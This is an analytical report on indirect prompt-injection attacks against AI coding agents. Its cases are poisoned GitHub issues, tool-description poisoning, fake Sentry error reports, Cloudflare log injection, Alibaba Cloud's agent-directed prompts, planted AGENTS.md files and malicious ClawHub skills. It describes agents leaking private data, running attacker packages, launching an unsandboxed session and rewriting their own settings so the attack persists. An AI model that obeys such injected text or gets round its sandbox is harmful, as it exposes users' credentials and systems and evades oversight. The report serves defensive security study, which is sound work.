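The SANDWORM_MODE worm had to install its own MCP server to reach the victim's agents. An attacker can skip that step if the user has already connected a legitimate server to a service that accepts text from strangers. When the agent requests data from the service, the server returns the attacker's text along with it. Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind through GitHub, the error tracker Sentry and Cloudflare's firewall logs. In December 2026, a large cloud provider admitted to putting instructions for agents into its own replies.

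### A public issue that opened private files

The early model for these attacks is a May 2025 demonstration. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who has connected Claude Desktop to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers' test account had a public repository for a small Pacman game and several private repositories. They opened an issue on the game, as any GitHub user could have done. In it, they complained that the author deserved more recognition and asked for a section about the author, based on the introductory files of all the author's repositories.

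The user then asked Claude Opus 4 to look at the open issues. It read the request, opened the private repositories and proposed a change to the public one. The proposed text, which anyone could read, named private projects and gave the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

GitHub's server had worked correctly, using access that the user had given it. Invariant, which sold security tools for agents, therefore concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison called the combination behind the attack a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile instructions and a way to send data out. The GitHub server supplied all three, so the user was vulnerable even without combining it with other tools. GitLost later exploited the same combination in an automatic workflow.

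In this case a user was present, and Claude Desktop asked for approval of each tool call by default. Invariant pointed out that many users allow every call and then stop watching. Reading an issue, opening a file and proposing a change are also ordinary steps, so a user who approved them one at a time might not have noticed that opening the file involved a private repository.

Invariant recommended restricting an agent to one repository per session. GitHub (2025) announced a different protection that August, saying its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. Scanning closes a common route for stealing credentials, but it would probably not have stopped Invariant's demonstration, because the leaked salary did not resemble a credential.

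### Tool poisoning and MCPTox

Invariant had published another attack, tool poisoning, a month earlier, in April 2025. In this attack, the hostile instructions are in the tool description. Invariant's example was a tool for adding two numbers, whose description contained a request for the user's SSH key, much like the requests in SANDWORM_MODE's descriptions ten months later. Users can reduce the risk of tool poisoning by installing servers only from publishers they trust, but this would not have helped in the GitHub demonstration, where GitHub published the server.

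MCPTox, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues released in August 2025, measured how often tool poisoning worked on AI models. It used 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, and its 1,312 test cases contained hostile descriptions written to make the model misuse the servers' legitimate tools. Of the 20 models tested, o1-mini had the highest attack success rate, at 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in fewer than 3% of cases. Attacks also failed when a model ignored the description or made a mistake, so a low refusal rate does not mean that all the other attacks succeeded. More capable models were often easier to attack, apparently because they followed instructions better. All of these models are now well over a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to current products.

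### How a fake error reached coding agents

Sentry collects crash reports from websites and apps so that programmers can fix the bugs. Much of a website's code runs in the visitor's browser, which must be able to report errors without a password. Sentry therefore gives each project a key called a Data Source Name, or DSN, and tells customers that they can safely include it in their pages. The key lets its holder send reports but not read them. Anyone who looks at a page's source can copy the key and send Sentry a fake error report.

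Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) showed that a fake bug report can hijack a coding agent that reads it. Tenet, which sells protection for agents, called the attack "agentjacking". Fake reports were mostly a nuisance when only programmers read them.

According to The Hacker News (2026), the attacker copies a DSN and sends Sentry a fake error. The error message and the names of some accompanying fields contain Markdown, a simple way of marking headings and code in plain text. Sentry stores the report like any other. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the project's unresolved errors, the agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server. The attacker's Markdown produces a section that looks like part of Sentry's own template and recommends a command as the "resolution". The agent runs the command with the developer's permissions.

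In Tenet's tests, the command downloaded and ran a harmless npm package that the researchers controlled. A hostile package could have taken cloud keys, GitHub tokens or SSH keys from the same computer, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*.

The developer's request helped the attacker. Someone who asks an agent to fix errors wants it to act on the contents of the error reports, and programmers often run diagnostic commands to find a fault. Tenet also told the agents in their standing instructions to treat tool output as untrusted, but they still ran the code. Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, told TechSpective (2026) that an agent regards the fix as the result of its own investigation, so a warning about outside data never seems to apply. Tenet has not shown that this happens inside the models, but the finding fits the experiments by Ye and colleagues, in which a text's style often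 influenced models more than the tag that marked its source.

### What Tenet's figures count

Tenet tested Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports an 85% success rate across the tested agents but gives no figures for each one, so it is unclear whether one resisted better than the others.

It is also hard to tell what the 85% is a percentage of. Tenet wrote that more than 100 agents had acted on injected errors. Hackread reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran the test package, whereas The Hacker News reports that Tenet tested the attack against more than 100 organisations and succeeded 85% of the time. A fake error does nothing until someone asks an agent to look at it, so the rate probably excludes errors that no agent read. If so, it measures how often agents obeyed the text after reading it,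 and an attacker who sent out fake errors at random would succeed much less often.

Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with a DSN through which it could inject errors. But a DSN is meant to accept errors from anyone. Only organisations that had connected a coding agent to Sentry and allowed it to run commands were at risk from the full attack, and the count doesn't measure how many had done so.

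One organisation whose agents ran the package was a company worth about $250 billion. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reported that a single injection had taken over all of the company's coding agents. Hackread's account is more modest and more plausible. It lists the company only among those where an assistant ran Tenet's code.

Agentjacking was an unusual demonstration because the code ran at real organisations. Hackread does not say whether they had agreed. If they hadn't, Tenet went considerably further than Aikido, which used a private copy of Google's workflow, even though Tenet's package was harmless. According to CPO Magazine, it is unclear whether any criminal had used the method. All the figures come from Tenet.

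### Who should fix it?

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June and published six days later. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry acknowledged the flaw but declined to fix its cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter that blocked a specific piece of text from Tenet's attack, but an attacker could get past it by using different text.

Sentry has a point, since it must accept reports from browsers it can't identify, and a genuine error message can contain almost anything. But it could have made its own advice harder to imitate, for instance by having its MCP server show a reporter's Markdown as plain text, separate from that advice. An agent might still obey a fix written in plain text, but the fix would no longer appear to come from Sentry.

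Sternberg does not think Sentry's answer excuses anyone. He compares the situation to the early years of cloud computing, when vendors and customers took a long time to agree who was responsible for which part of security. In his view, Anthropic can't know enough about each customer's business to tell a normal package installation from a malicious one, and Sentry can't see what an agent does with an error report. Neither The Next Web nor The Hacker News reported a reply from Anthropic, OpenAI or the company behind Cursor.

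### Firewall logs and a second agent's word

The pattern soon appeared in other services, including Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing projects. In July, Underhill (2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden instructions there could lead a coding agent to use the developer's permissions to reach sensitive data. Underhill described a possible attack, not an actual theft.

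Tenet presented a follow-up, "Ghostjacking", at the DEF CON conference on 9 August. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* explains how it worked with Cloudflare, whose firewall blocks suspicious web requests and logs them. Each request includes a line that identifies the browser. Tenet put its instructions in that line, disguised as a security scanner's finding, and deliberately triggered the firewall. When Cloudflare blocked the request, it also logged the instructions.

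The victim's agent, Cursor, had one connection for reading the logs and another for changing Cloudflare settings. When the user asked it to review the log, it tried to fix the supposed fault by changing the company's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers where to send traffic. Visitors and email could then go to the attacker's domain. Against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the attack succeeded 90% of the time. In a similar attack on Datadog, Tenet used keys that websites had left in public view. It found more than 2,700 of them.

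Tenet also returned to Sentry, which has its own AI agent, Seer. When Cursor requested help with an error, Seer read the fake report and presented the attacker's fix as its own analysis. Cursor followed the analysis and ran the package. Separating Sentry's own text from text submitted by outsiders would not be enough to prevent this, because the attacker's advice reached Cursor as Seer's output.

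The press again made the exposure sound larger than the evidence supports. *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026) reported that half of Fortune 500 companies were vulnerable. That figure seems to rest on market share, since the same article says 42% of these companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. A company can use either without connecting an agent to it. SC Media reports that Tenet found 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, including six confirmed members of the Fortune 500.

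Tenet said it had reported everything to the companies concerned, and that they had fixed what they could before the talk. Anthropic, for example, patched a separate flaw, specific to Claude Desktop, that let a hostile document send data out of the app's sandbox by supplying the attacker's own access token. But Tenet said that Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry acknowledge they can't fix the wider problem from their side.

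### Alibaba Cloud's instructions to its customers' agents

In the cases described so far, an outsider wrote the hostile text and a legitimate service passed it on. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which the service wrote the text itself.

In the week of 30 November 2026, a developer was using an agent with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, requests to several services, including computing, databases and billing, began to fail. Some of the replies contained about 7,000 bytes of English text addressed to the agent. In it, a self-described "analysis proxy" asked for the computer's login name, the email address on the user's code commits, the public IP address and the address of the project's repository. It also asked which model the agent ran on, what task and instructions it had, and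 which tools it could use.

The developer, who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX, supplied none of this text. To rule out a tampered tool, he repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, which was valid for Alibaba Cloud's domain. The text appeared only when a request carried the exact string that the official tool uses to identify itself. One other forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

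Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that it had sent the text. It called this a security measure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by the large number of requests the agent had made, and said it would use the details only for security. It promised to use such measures in future only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts. This explanation does not fully match the developer's tests, in which a single request was enough to trigger the text, although the earlier hour of heavy use may have marked his account or machine. There is no evidence that any agent handed over the data, and the company has not said whether it received any.

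By the usual definition this was indirect prompt injection, since the text contained instructions for the agent to serve someone other than its user. But the customer had chosen Alibaba Cloud and given the agent a login for its services. A provider may reasonably slow down or block suspicious traffic and ask customers to prove who they are. To do their jobs well, agents also need to follow some instructions in error messages, such as to wait a minute before trying again.

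The episode is hard to defend because Alibaba Cloud put its questions to the agent when it could have asked the customer, who would have been free to refuse. Some of the details it requested, such as the agent's name, might help identify abuse. It is harder to see why the company needed the agent's instructions or the address of the customer's code.

The case also shows a weakness in defences that depend on knowing where a text came from. The certificate proved that the reply came from Alibaba Cloud, so an agent that trusted official providers would have had good reason to comply. If more services adopted the practice, attackers could copy it, for example by using a fake Sentry error to request the same details in the name of preventing abuse.

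### Finding exposed tools from their descriptions

People found most of these weaknesses by trying an attack on a particular service. In September, Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) that a tool's description alone is often enough to predict that the tool will pass on a stranger's instructions. Their method is meant for servers that outsiders can't inspect. Of 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry, 3,007 offered a remote service without publishing a package or a link to their source code. Planting test instructions in a live service can also be unethical, since other people's agents might read them.

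The researchers' program, MCPSEC, uses GPT-5.4 to read each tool's name, description and list of inputs. The model first guesses where the tool gets its data and how the data reaches the agent. It then rates each path on four points:

- whether the outside text arrives intact
- how easily an attacker can write to the source
- whether the output can express an instruction at all
- whether the server filters it

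A tool that returns an account balance scores low because a number can't contain instructions, while one that returns comments on an issue scores high. For each path that looks dangerous, MCPSEC writes an attack scenario for a person to test later.

Zhang and colleagues randomly selected 20 of 86 popular servers and took up to ten tools from each, 177 in all. The sample included GitHub's and Sentry's official servers. Using controlled attacks, the researchers confirmed that 95 of the tools (54%) were vulnerable. MCPSEC had flagged 94 of those 95, at an average cost of $1.65 per server. A simpler agent that used the same model and could revise its answers found 81.

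"Vulnerable" here means only that an attacker's text can reach the model in a form that could work as an instruction, whether or not any particular model would obey it. The researchers could not test some of the other 82 tools for ethical or practical reasons, so 54% is a minimum for this sample. The figure can't be applied to MCP servers in general, because the researchers chose from popular projects with public code.

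The detection rate of 98.9% is also less impressive because MCPSEC flagged 143 of the 177 tools, and a program that flagged every tool would have scored 100%. The researchers confirmed about two thirds of MCPSEC's warnings, compared with 83% of the simpler agent's 98. Some of the unconfirmed warnings may be correct, but users can expect more false alarms and fewer misses from MCPSEC than from the simpler agent. The evaluators, who were among the paper's authors, read the source code and judged 35 of the 143 attack scenarios implausible.

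When a scenario failed, it was usually because the server happened to shorten or reformat the outside text during normal processing. Only six of the 143 flagged tools had effective filtering, and 132 had none. The developers seem to have assumed that any valid reply from a service was safe for a model to read. Tenet exploited the same assumption at Sentry.

The simpler agent's mistakes show how easily a reviewer can wrongly trust the data a service returns. Twelve of its 14 misses were in collaboration services such as GitHub and Slack, where it treated actions like merging a proposed change or looking up a user's profile as trusted. MCPSEC checked each field in the replies and identified those that other users can write, such as the title of a change or the biography in a profile.

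One of MCPSEC's scenarios led to a working attack through the official server for Chrome's developer tools. In a laboratory demonstration with a locally hosted model, the researchers planted fake login data in a browser and asked an agent to summarise a web page. Instructions in the page made the agent run a script that sent the login data to another server.

MCPSEC would be little help against tool poisoning because it relies on tool descriptions being truthful. It also examines each tool separately, so it does not look for combinations like the one in the Cloudflare attack, where the agent read the hostile text through one connection and changed the DNS records through another.

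## Instruction files planted on a user's computer, October 2026

In the attacks through Sentry and Cloudflare, the hostile text reached the agent only after the user asked for data from a connected service. A coding agent, however, loads an instruction file as soon as it starts. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attempt to exploit this, in which an agent on a customer's computer, following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, tried to install a known malicious package.

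Forever Security's monitoring software blocked the installation before any code ran, so this real-world attempt failed. The company sells monitoring for AI agents and is the only source for the event and for nearly every figure about it.

### What happened on the customer's computer

The investigation began with an alert about function-color, an npm package from a malware campaign called MALFEX. Arghire (2026) reports in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* that the attackers have published eight packages since August 2023. Blocking a known package is routine, but the researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, looked further because the agent's instructions had come from the Downloads folder rather than from a project or one of its packages.

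The file was about 13 KB long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026), a section near the end presented the installation as setting up tools before starting the user's task. Khan had used much the same excuse in the test titles for Cline's triage agent.

Nobody has established how the file got there. A website could have saved it, the user could have unpacked it from an archive, or a program already on the computer could have written it. Attackers do hide such files in projects. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file in the Cursor folder of a supposed coding challenge that security engines missed for several days. Researchers at NVIDIA had shown that a program can write such a file, using a compromised software library that created an AGENTS.md file when it detected Codex.

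The type of attack depends on how the file got onto the computer. If a website saved it, this was injection as entry, because the attacker had no other access to the computer. If malware wrote it, this was prompt as payload, and blocking function-color would have left the earlier infection in place.

The choice of package is also puzzling. Marc David writes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026) that MALFEX delivers malware to Windows systems, but that the planted file started the installation through a macOS program. If both descriptions are right, the package may not have worked on the Macs the file was written for. Forever Security still advises treating any machine with function-color on it as compromised.

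### How a website could plant the file

Weizman and Samet think the web is the most likely source of danger, where an attack can combine two behaviours that are harmless separately. A web page can start a download without a click and choose the file's name and contents. Operating systems make this fairly safe by blocking downloaded programs until the user approves them. They don't apply that check to text files, which can't do anything by themselves. But a coding agent that starts in the same folder will read a file named AGENTS.md and may run the commands in it.

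The researchers built a page that saved such a file when a visitor clicked away from it. David reports that when the news site BleepingComputer tried the page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a download notification, while Brave asked first. A person at the screen would therefore have some chance of noticing. Weizman and Samet reply that agents now do much of the browsing, often with nobody watching.

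The attack also works only if the user starts an agent in Downloads. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded. Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, and it counted more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. It also says that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser.

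These numbers show that the habit exists but not how common it is. The customers are companies, so a single employee may be enough to put a company in the exposed half, and Forever Security gives no total to compare the 1,300 sessions with. Its executive summary also goes too far in claiming that nobody has to click anything or make a mistake. Somebody has to open an agent in a folder of files from strangers, which both OpenAI and Anthropic advise against.

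The company has shown that this route works, but not that the attacker used it. Some press coverage blurred the difference between the event and the later tests. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) summarised the case as a planted file that tricked Codex into installing malware, although Codex did that only in the researchers' laboratory.

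### Codex and Claude Code in the laboratory

To test Codex, Weizman and Samet put the attacker's own file in an isolated virtual machine. Codex followed the file's instructions and added an MCP server to its settings, under a name that suggested ordinary project tools. The command for starting this server installed function-color.

Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, which blocked the network access that the installation needed, so Codex launched a second Codex session with the sandbox and approval requests switched off. David writes that this idea was in the attacker's instructions, but *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the researchers as calling the setting that removed the protections "a flag the model wrote itself". Both could be true if the file asked for a second session and Codex worked out the command. It would be more worrying if Codex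 also came up with the idea, because an attacker would then only have to name a goal and the agent would find its own way past the sandbox.

The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened the calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. The rate therefore measures how often Codex ran the attacker's command, and gives little evidence of what the malware would have done afterwards.

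For the Claude Code test, Weizman and Samet wrote a different file themselves, a CLAUDE.md that nobody has found on a customer's computer. Its instructions were to send Claude's requests through the researchers' server, which was disguised as an internal company gateway. When Claude made the change, its requests went to that server along with the user's login token. The researchers then used the token to access Anthropic's real service as the user.

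Claude changed the setting in about half of the tests. Cornelißen reports that Claude usually needs the user's approval for such a change and often refused to make it. The researchers got their own code to run within the same session only about a fifth of the time. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* gives a rate of one half for running code, but Cornelißen and David both use that figure for the changed setting or the leaked token.

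Forever Security found Claude harder to fool, but the figures of 90 and 50 are not directly comparable because the two agents read different files, by different writers, that asked for different things. A fair comparison would give both agents equivalent requests under the same approval settings.

The reports also leave out the number of attempts and the versions of the models. The true success rate on Codex could plausibly be as low as 59% if 10 of 11 attempts succeeded, but is unlikely to be below 86% if 182 of 200 did. Academic researchers usually publish these details. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026), a benchmark of attacks through GitHub issues, reports an overall success rate of 79% across 4,176 runs, using 696 hostile variants of six issues. Some of the variants tried to make agents alter their instruction files, but the overall rate isn't directly comparable with Forever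 Security's figures.

### Changes that outlast the session

An ordinary injection ends when the user closes the session, because the hostile text is no longer in the model's input. An attacker can make the attack last longer by getting the agent to edit its own settings. The program around the model reads these settings at the start of each session and does what they specify before the model sees any text.

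In the Codex test, the agent added the new server to a settings file for the whole computer. Every later Codex session would have started the server, even in an unrelated project, and deleting the AGENTS.md from Downloads would not have removed it. The SANDWORM_MODE worm left a hostile server behind in a similar way, but it had to run its own code to change the settings, whereas Codex made the change for the attacker.

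The change to Claude Code had a narrower reach because it affected the settings of only one folder, but it gave the attacker more control over later sessions there. Claude Code sends requests to the address in its settings, which normally leads to Anthropic's model. If the address leads to an attacker's server instead, that server can return its own tool calls, such as shell commands, and Claude Code will handle them as if the model had requested them. The attacker then doesn't need to persuade a model to do anything. A user who finds such a change has to undo the setting by hand and replace the login token.

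Hostile instructions in a file can also outlast those from a web page within a single session. When a conversation grows too long, agents replace the older parts with a summary, which may omit a hostile passage from a web page. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) points out that Codex keeps the contents of AGENTS.md through this step. It adds that programmers expect to find these files in a project, so they seldom review them as carefully as the files that control their build workflows.

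### One file for several agents

Forever Security needed two files for its tests partly because Codex and Claude Code have different settings. The different file names are becoming less of an obstacle to using a single file. Claude Code used to look only for CLAUDE.md, but Cornelißen reports that since September 2026 it loads AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md. Prompt Security found that Visual Studio Code automatically includes AGENTS.md in requests to its chat agent. In the company's demonstration, a harmless-looking AGENTS.md led the agent to email internal data to an outsider.

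A hostile file may not work in every agent that reads its format. The file from the customer's computer would probably have achieved little in Claude Code because its only hostile section was written for Codex's settings. A longer file could include instructions for several products, much as SANDWORM_MODE contained the locations of five assistants' settings.

Claude Code also searches more folders than Codex. At the start of a session, it looks for AGENTS.md in the current folder and every folder above it. If someone unpacks a harmless project inside Downloads and starts Claude Code in the project's folder, Claude may load an AGENTS.md that a website left in Downloads. A personal CLAUDE.md in the user's Claude settings does not prevent this. According to the OpenAI documentation that David cites, Codex first looks for the root of a project and uses the current folder only if it can't find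 one. A stray file in Downloads should therefore be less likely to affect Codex in a properly set-up project below it.

### What a folder-trust prompt covers

Most coding agents ask whether the user trusts a folder before they act on certain files in it. Codex, for example, follows an AGENTS.md only in a trusted folder. This check does not stop the Downloads attack if the user has already worked in Downloads. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) explains that the folder counts as trusted from then on. The paper also covers a tampered Claude Code extension from the same month.

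When users answer the prompt, they approve a whole folder based on what it contains at the time. This is reasonable for a project folder, whose contents usually change only when the user or a colleague changes them. But the Downloads folder changes whenever a browser saves a file, so a user who truthfully answered in March that it was safe has in effect also approved a file that arrives in October.

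Users may also not realise how much they are agreeing to. Adversa AI's *SymJack* cites the company's earlier finding that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub Copilot CLI all start any MCP servers a project defines as soon as the user accepts the prompt.

Other hostile text doesn't trigger a trust warning. The Hacker News (2026) described a demonstration in July in which the attacker used only a project's README, which recommended running a security check script before proposing changes. When the user asked the agent for a security test, the agent read the README, assumed the script was part of the task and ran the attacker's program. Claude Code shows its trust warning for files that configure the agent, not for documentation such as a README.

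### Is there anything to patch?

Forever Security wrote that "there is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch". In its view, an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed, like a browser that displays a phishing page. The danger comes from the folder in which the user starts the agent. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* found no public response from either company by 2 November.

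OpenAI had, however, answered a similar report from NVIDIA. In that demonstration, the AGENTS.md written by the compromised library led Codex to add a five-minute delay to a program and leave it out of its summary. According to a summary on daily.dev, OpenAI concluded that the risk was not significantly greater than that of any compromised library. This is a fair answer to NVIDIA, because a hostile library that is already running could have altered the program itself. It would not be a good answer to Forever Security, because a web page that saves a text file can't run anything, and the attacker gains that ability only when the agent obeys the file.

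The comparison with browsers also weakens the company's case. Browser makers added warnings about known phishing pages rather than leaving the problem to users, and they mark downloaded files so that the operating system can ask the user before running a program. An agent could check for the same mark before loading an instruction file, or ask the user again when such a file appears in a previously trusted folder. It could also refuse to make changes to its own settings that are prompted by something it read. Claude Code's approval step for the changed address already does some of this, and may partly explain why the attack failed half the time.

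Vendors have fixed similar problems before. According to The Hacker News, the report on the README demonstration noted that Anthropic had released three patches in six months for attacks that used configuration files. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* describes an attack, found by Manifold Security, that works when a user receives a project as a ready-made folder, for instance in a zip file or on a shared drive. Claude Code, Cursor and the agent Goose had patches by the time Manifold published, but Codex and three other agents were still vulnerable, and a second method still worked against Claude Code.

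"Nothing to patch" is right in that no single line of code is broken, but vendors can still do useful things about the problem. The company has a commercial reason to prefer the reading that they can't, since customers need outside monitoring more if they can't expect a fix. Its product did stop this attack, but by recognising a package that researchers had already exposed, after the campaign had gone unnoticed for roughly two years. A package nobody had reported would have been harder to catch.

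### A hostile command that was not in the repository

A careful reader could have noticed that a passage in the planted AGENTS.md was wrong. In June 2026, *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) demonstrated an attack that used no such passage. Hall and Engelbrecht work for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding vulnerabilities in AI systems, which pays outside researchers and sells a scanner.

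They prepared a repository for an invented software platform. The setup notes explained how to install its packages and then initialise it, as many genuine projects do. If anyone used the software before initialising it, it stopped with an error message that named the initialisation command. That command ran a script, which looked up a value in the public records of an internet domain and executed it. The attacker controlled the domain and had stored a hostile command in those records.

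The developer asked Claude Code only to get the project running. Claude installed the packages, tried the software and hit the error. It then ran the suggested command, as a programmer would, and the script fetched and executed the attacker's text. This opened a connection that let the attacker run commands on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions. The developer saw only two lines reporting a normal setup. The attacker could have taken any passwords and keys in the environment, or installed something that would remain after the connection closed.

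Hall and Engelbrecht stress that the repository contained no malicious code, and SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* repeats this. The final command was not in the repository, but the script contained a line that would execute whatever text the domain returned. An experienced reviewer who opened the script would have good reason to question that line. The demonstration relied on nobody reading the script that closely before Claude ran it.

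A person who followed the setup notes by hand would have suffered the same attack, so confusion between instructions and data explains less here than in the Downloads case. Claude was doing what the user had asked, and getting an unfamiliar project to run means executing a stranger's code. The agent made things worse by going straight from the error to the suggested fix without giving the developer a chance to read the script. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show everything a setup command will run, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts download.

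This was a laboratory demonstration, and the account gives neither a success rate nor the model version. It suggests a limit to the judgement Claude showed in February, when it refused the altered CLAUDE.md at ambient-code. The demands in that file were plainly out of place in a code review, whereas every request Claude saw in the 0DIN repository was a plausible part of the job. Rescanning the repository later would not help much either, because the attacker can replace the hostile command at any time by editing the domain's record, without changing any file in the project.

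## Malicious skills and the marketplaces that distribute extensions

The attack using the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder depended on someone starting an agent there. Attacking through a malicious skill is easier because users install skills on purpose and want their agents to follow the instructions. In early 2026, attackers published hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, the agent that Cline's users later received without asking for it.

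### When the instructions are the product

In the attack through Sentry, the hostile text had to look like part of an error report. A skill consists of instructions, so its author can instruct the agent openly. Separating instructions from data would help in most of the other cases, but it is a weaker defence against malicious skills. A model that did this perfectly would ignore an instruction in an error report but still follow an installed skill, because the user installed it to instruct the agent.

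A malicious skill is a kind of Trojan horse, a program that appears useful but does harm. If the agent carries out the harmful step, the attacker first gains access to the machine through prompt injection. The attack is ordinary fraud if the user carries out the step by hand, and no improvement to the model would prevent it.

Unit 42 notes that such a skill can reach files, the shell and stored credentials without a conventional exploit, because nothing separates the skill's instructions from the agent's authority. Its conclusion that installation gives "complete control over the agent's identity" is a little too strong for skills that contain only text, because the model may refuse, as Claude did at ambient-code, or the program around it may ask the user for approval. But a skill can also include scripts, which do the same thing every time they run.

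### The ClawHub campaign

The cybersecurity site Secure Blink dates the first malicious uploads, at least 14 of them, to 27–29 January 2026. By 1 February there were more than 230 across ClawHub and GitHub. According to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish skills.

The security company Koi then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with help from an OpenClaw agent called Alex. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Koi found 341 malicious skills, or 12% of the registry. Koi attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) also reports this attribution.

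The skills looked like useful tools, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a YouTube video summariser. Their instructions falsely listed another piece of software as a prerequisite. That software installed Atomic Stealer, which steals data from Macs. Khan's test titles and the AGENTS.md file in Downloads used much the same excuse.

According to Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, the instructions directed agents to fetch and run the program, which looked for browser passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Users could also have followed the instructions by hand, so the number of malicious skills doesn't show how often an agent ran the program.

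This was a real attack on the public. VPN Central reports thousands of downloads, but that doesn't show that anyone installed the fake prerequisite or lost data.

OpenClaw's creator responded on 2–3 February by adding a way for users to report skills. Reporting helps later users more than the person who reports a skill, because a password stealer may have already taken that person's passwords by the time anyone notices it. VPN Central says that many of the malicious skills stayed online after the registry began removing them.

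### Why the counts differ

Other researchers have produced very different figures for how many skills are dangerous.

| Reported by | Skills examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The Hacker News | All 2,857 on ClawHub in early February | Koi judged 341 malicious (12%) |
| VPN Central | ClawHub skills up to 5 February | 1,184 malicious skills from 12 accounts |
| Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills from the platform's first weeks | Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% |
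| Trent | Skills in Snyk's ToxicSkills study | 13.4% had at least one critical issue |
| Trent | Nearly 100,000 skills in a later analysis | 157 confirmed malicious (about 0.16%) |

The figure of 1,184 probably comes from *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy. It is more than three times Koi's total from a few days earlier. The attackers may have kept uploading, or the researchers may have counted everything the 12 accounts ever published, including skills that ClawHub had already removed. One account published 677 of the 1,184 skills.

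Snyk's 13.4% and Koi's 12% measure different things. Snyk's critical issues included exposed secrets, such as a password left in a skill by mistake, which make a skill unsafe even when its author isn't an attacker.

The later analysis found fewer malicious skills than Koi did, although it covered about 35 times as many skills. It counted only confirmed cases, which lowers the total. Koi had also examined one registry during a campaign, when a randomly chosen skill was far riskier than usual. More than half of the 157 confirmed cases came from one attacker, who used a template to imitate well-known brands. Because so few people uploaded most of the malicious skills, the percentages mainly reflect how active those people were and could change greatly within a week.

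Bitdefender, Koi, Snyk, Antiy and Trend Micro all sell security products. Trend Micro separately confirmed that skills on ClawHub were distributing Atomic Stealer, so the campaign is well established, but its size is uncertain.

### Reviewing a text for its meaning

A careful review at upload would probably have caught most of ClawHavoc. Hundreds of skills made the same kind of request and led to the same malware, so a reviewer who recognised one could have searched for the rest. The attacker with the brand template would have been easy to trace for the same reason. A registry can also check scripts for known malware and look closely at accounts that publish hundreds of skills in a few days.

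A skill that contains no malware is harder to judge. Its author can host the harmful program on another website and include only an instruction to install it from a link, as in ClawHavoc. A reviewer then has to follow the link, and the author can keep a harmless program there until the skill is approved, then replace it. The author can also use no program and instruct the agent to send a file somewhere. Trent notes that traditional scanners often miss instructions written as prose.

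Suppose someone publishes a skill for backing up a programmer's settings. Its instructions are to collect the settings files, including those that hold access keys, and upload them to a named address. This is what the user wants if the address belongs to a backup service they have chosen, but it is theft if the address belongs to the skill's author. The text could be identical in both cases, so a reviewer would also need to know who controlled the address and what the user had agreed to.

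A language model can interpret the meaning of text, which an ordinary scanner can't, but it also lacks that information. A hostile author can also write instructions for the reviewing model, as the attacker at ambient-code did.

False alarms are another problem, because many legitimate skills need to run commands or use credentials. A scanner that caught all 157 malicious skills in the large analysis and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would report about 1,000 legitimate skills, so roughly six out of seven warnings would be wrong. A registry would anger skill authors if it blocked every flagged skill, but users left to decide for themselves would learn to ignore the warnings.

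Truong-Le and colleagues count attacks that depend on a model following instructions in text separately from attacks that depend on code, even when both arrive in the same skill. Marketplaces need to review both the text and the code, because either can be harmful when the other is not. For example, a politely written skill can include a script that steals keys.

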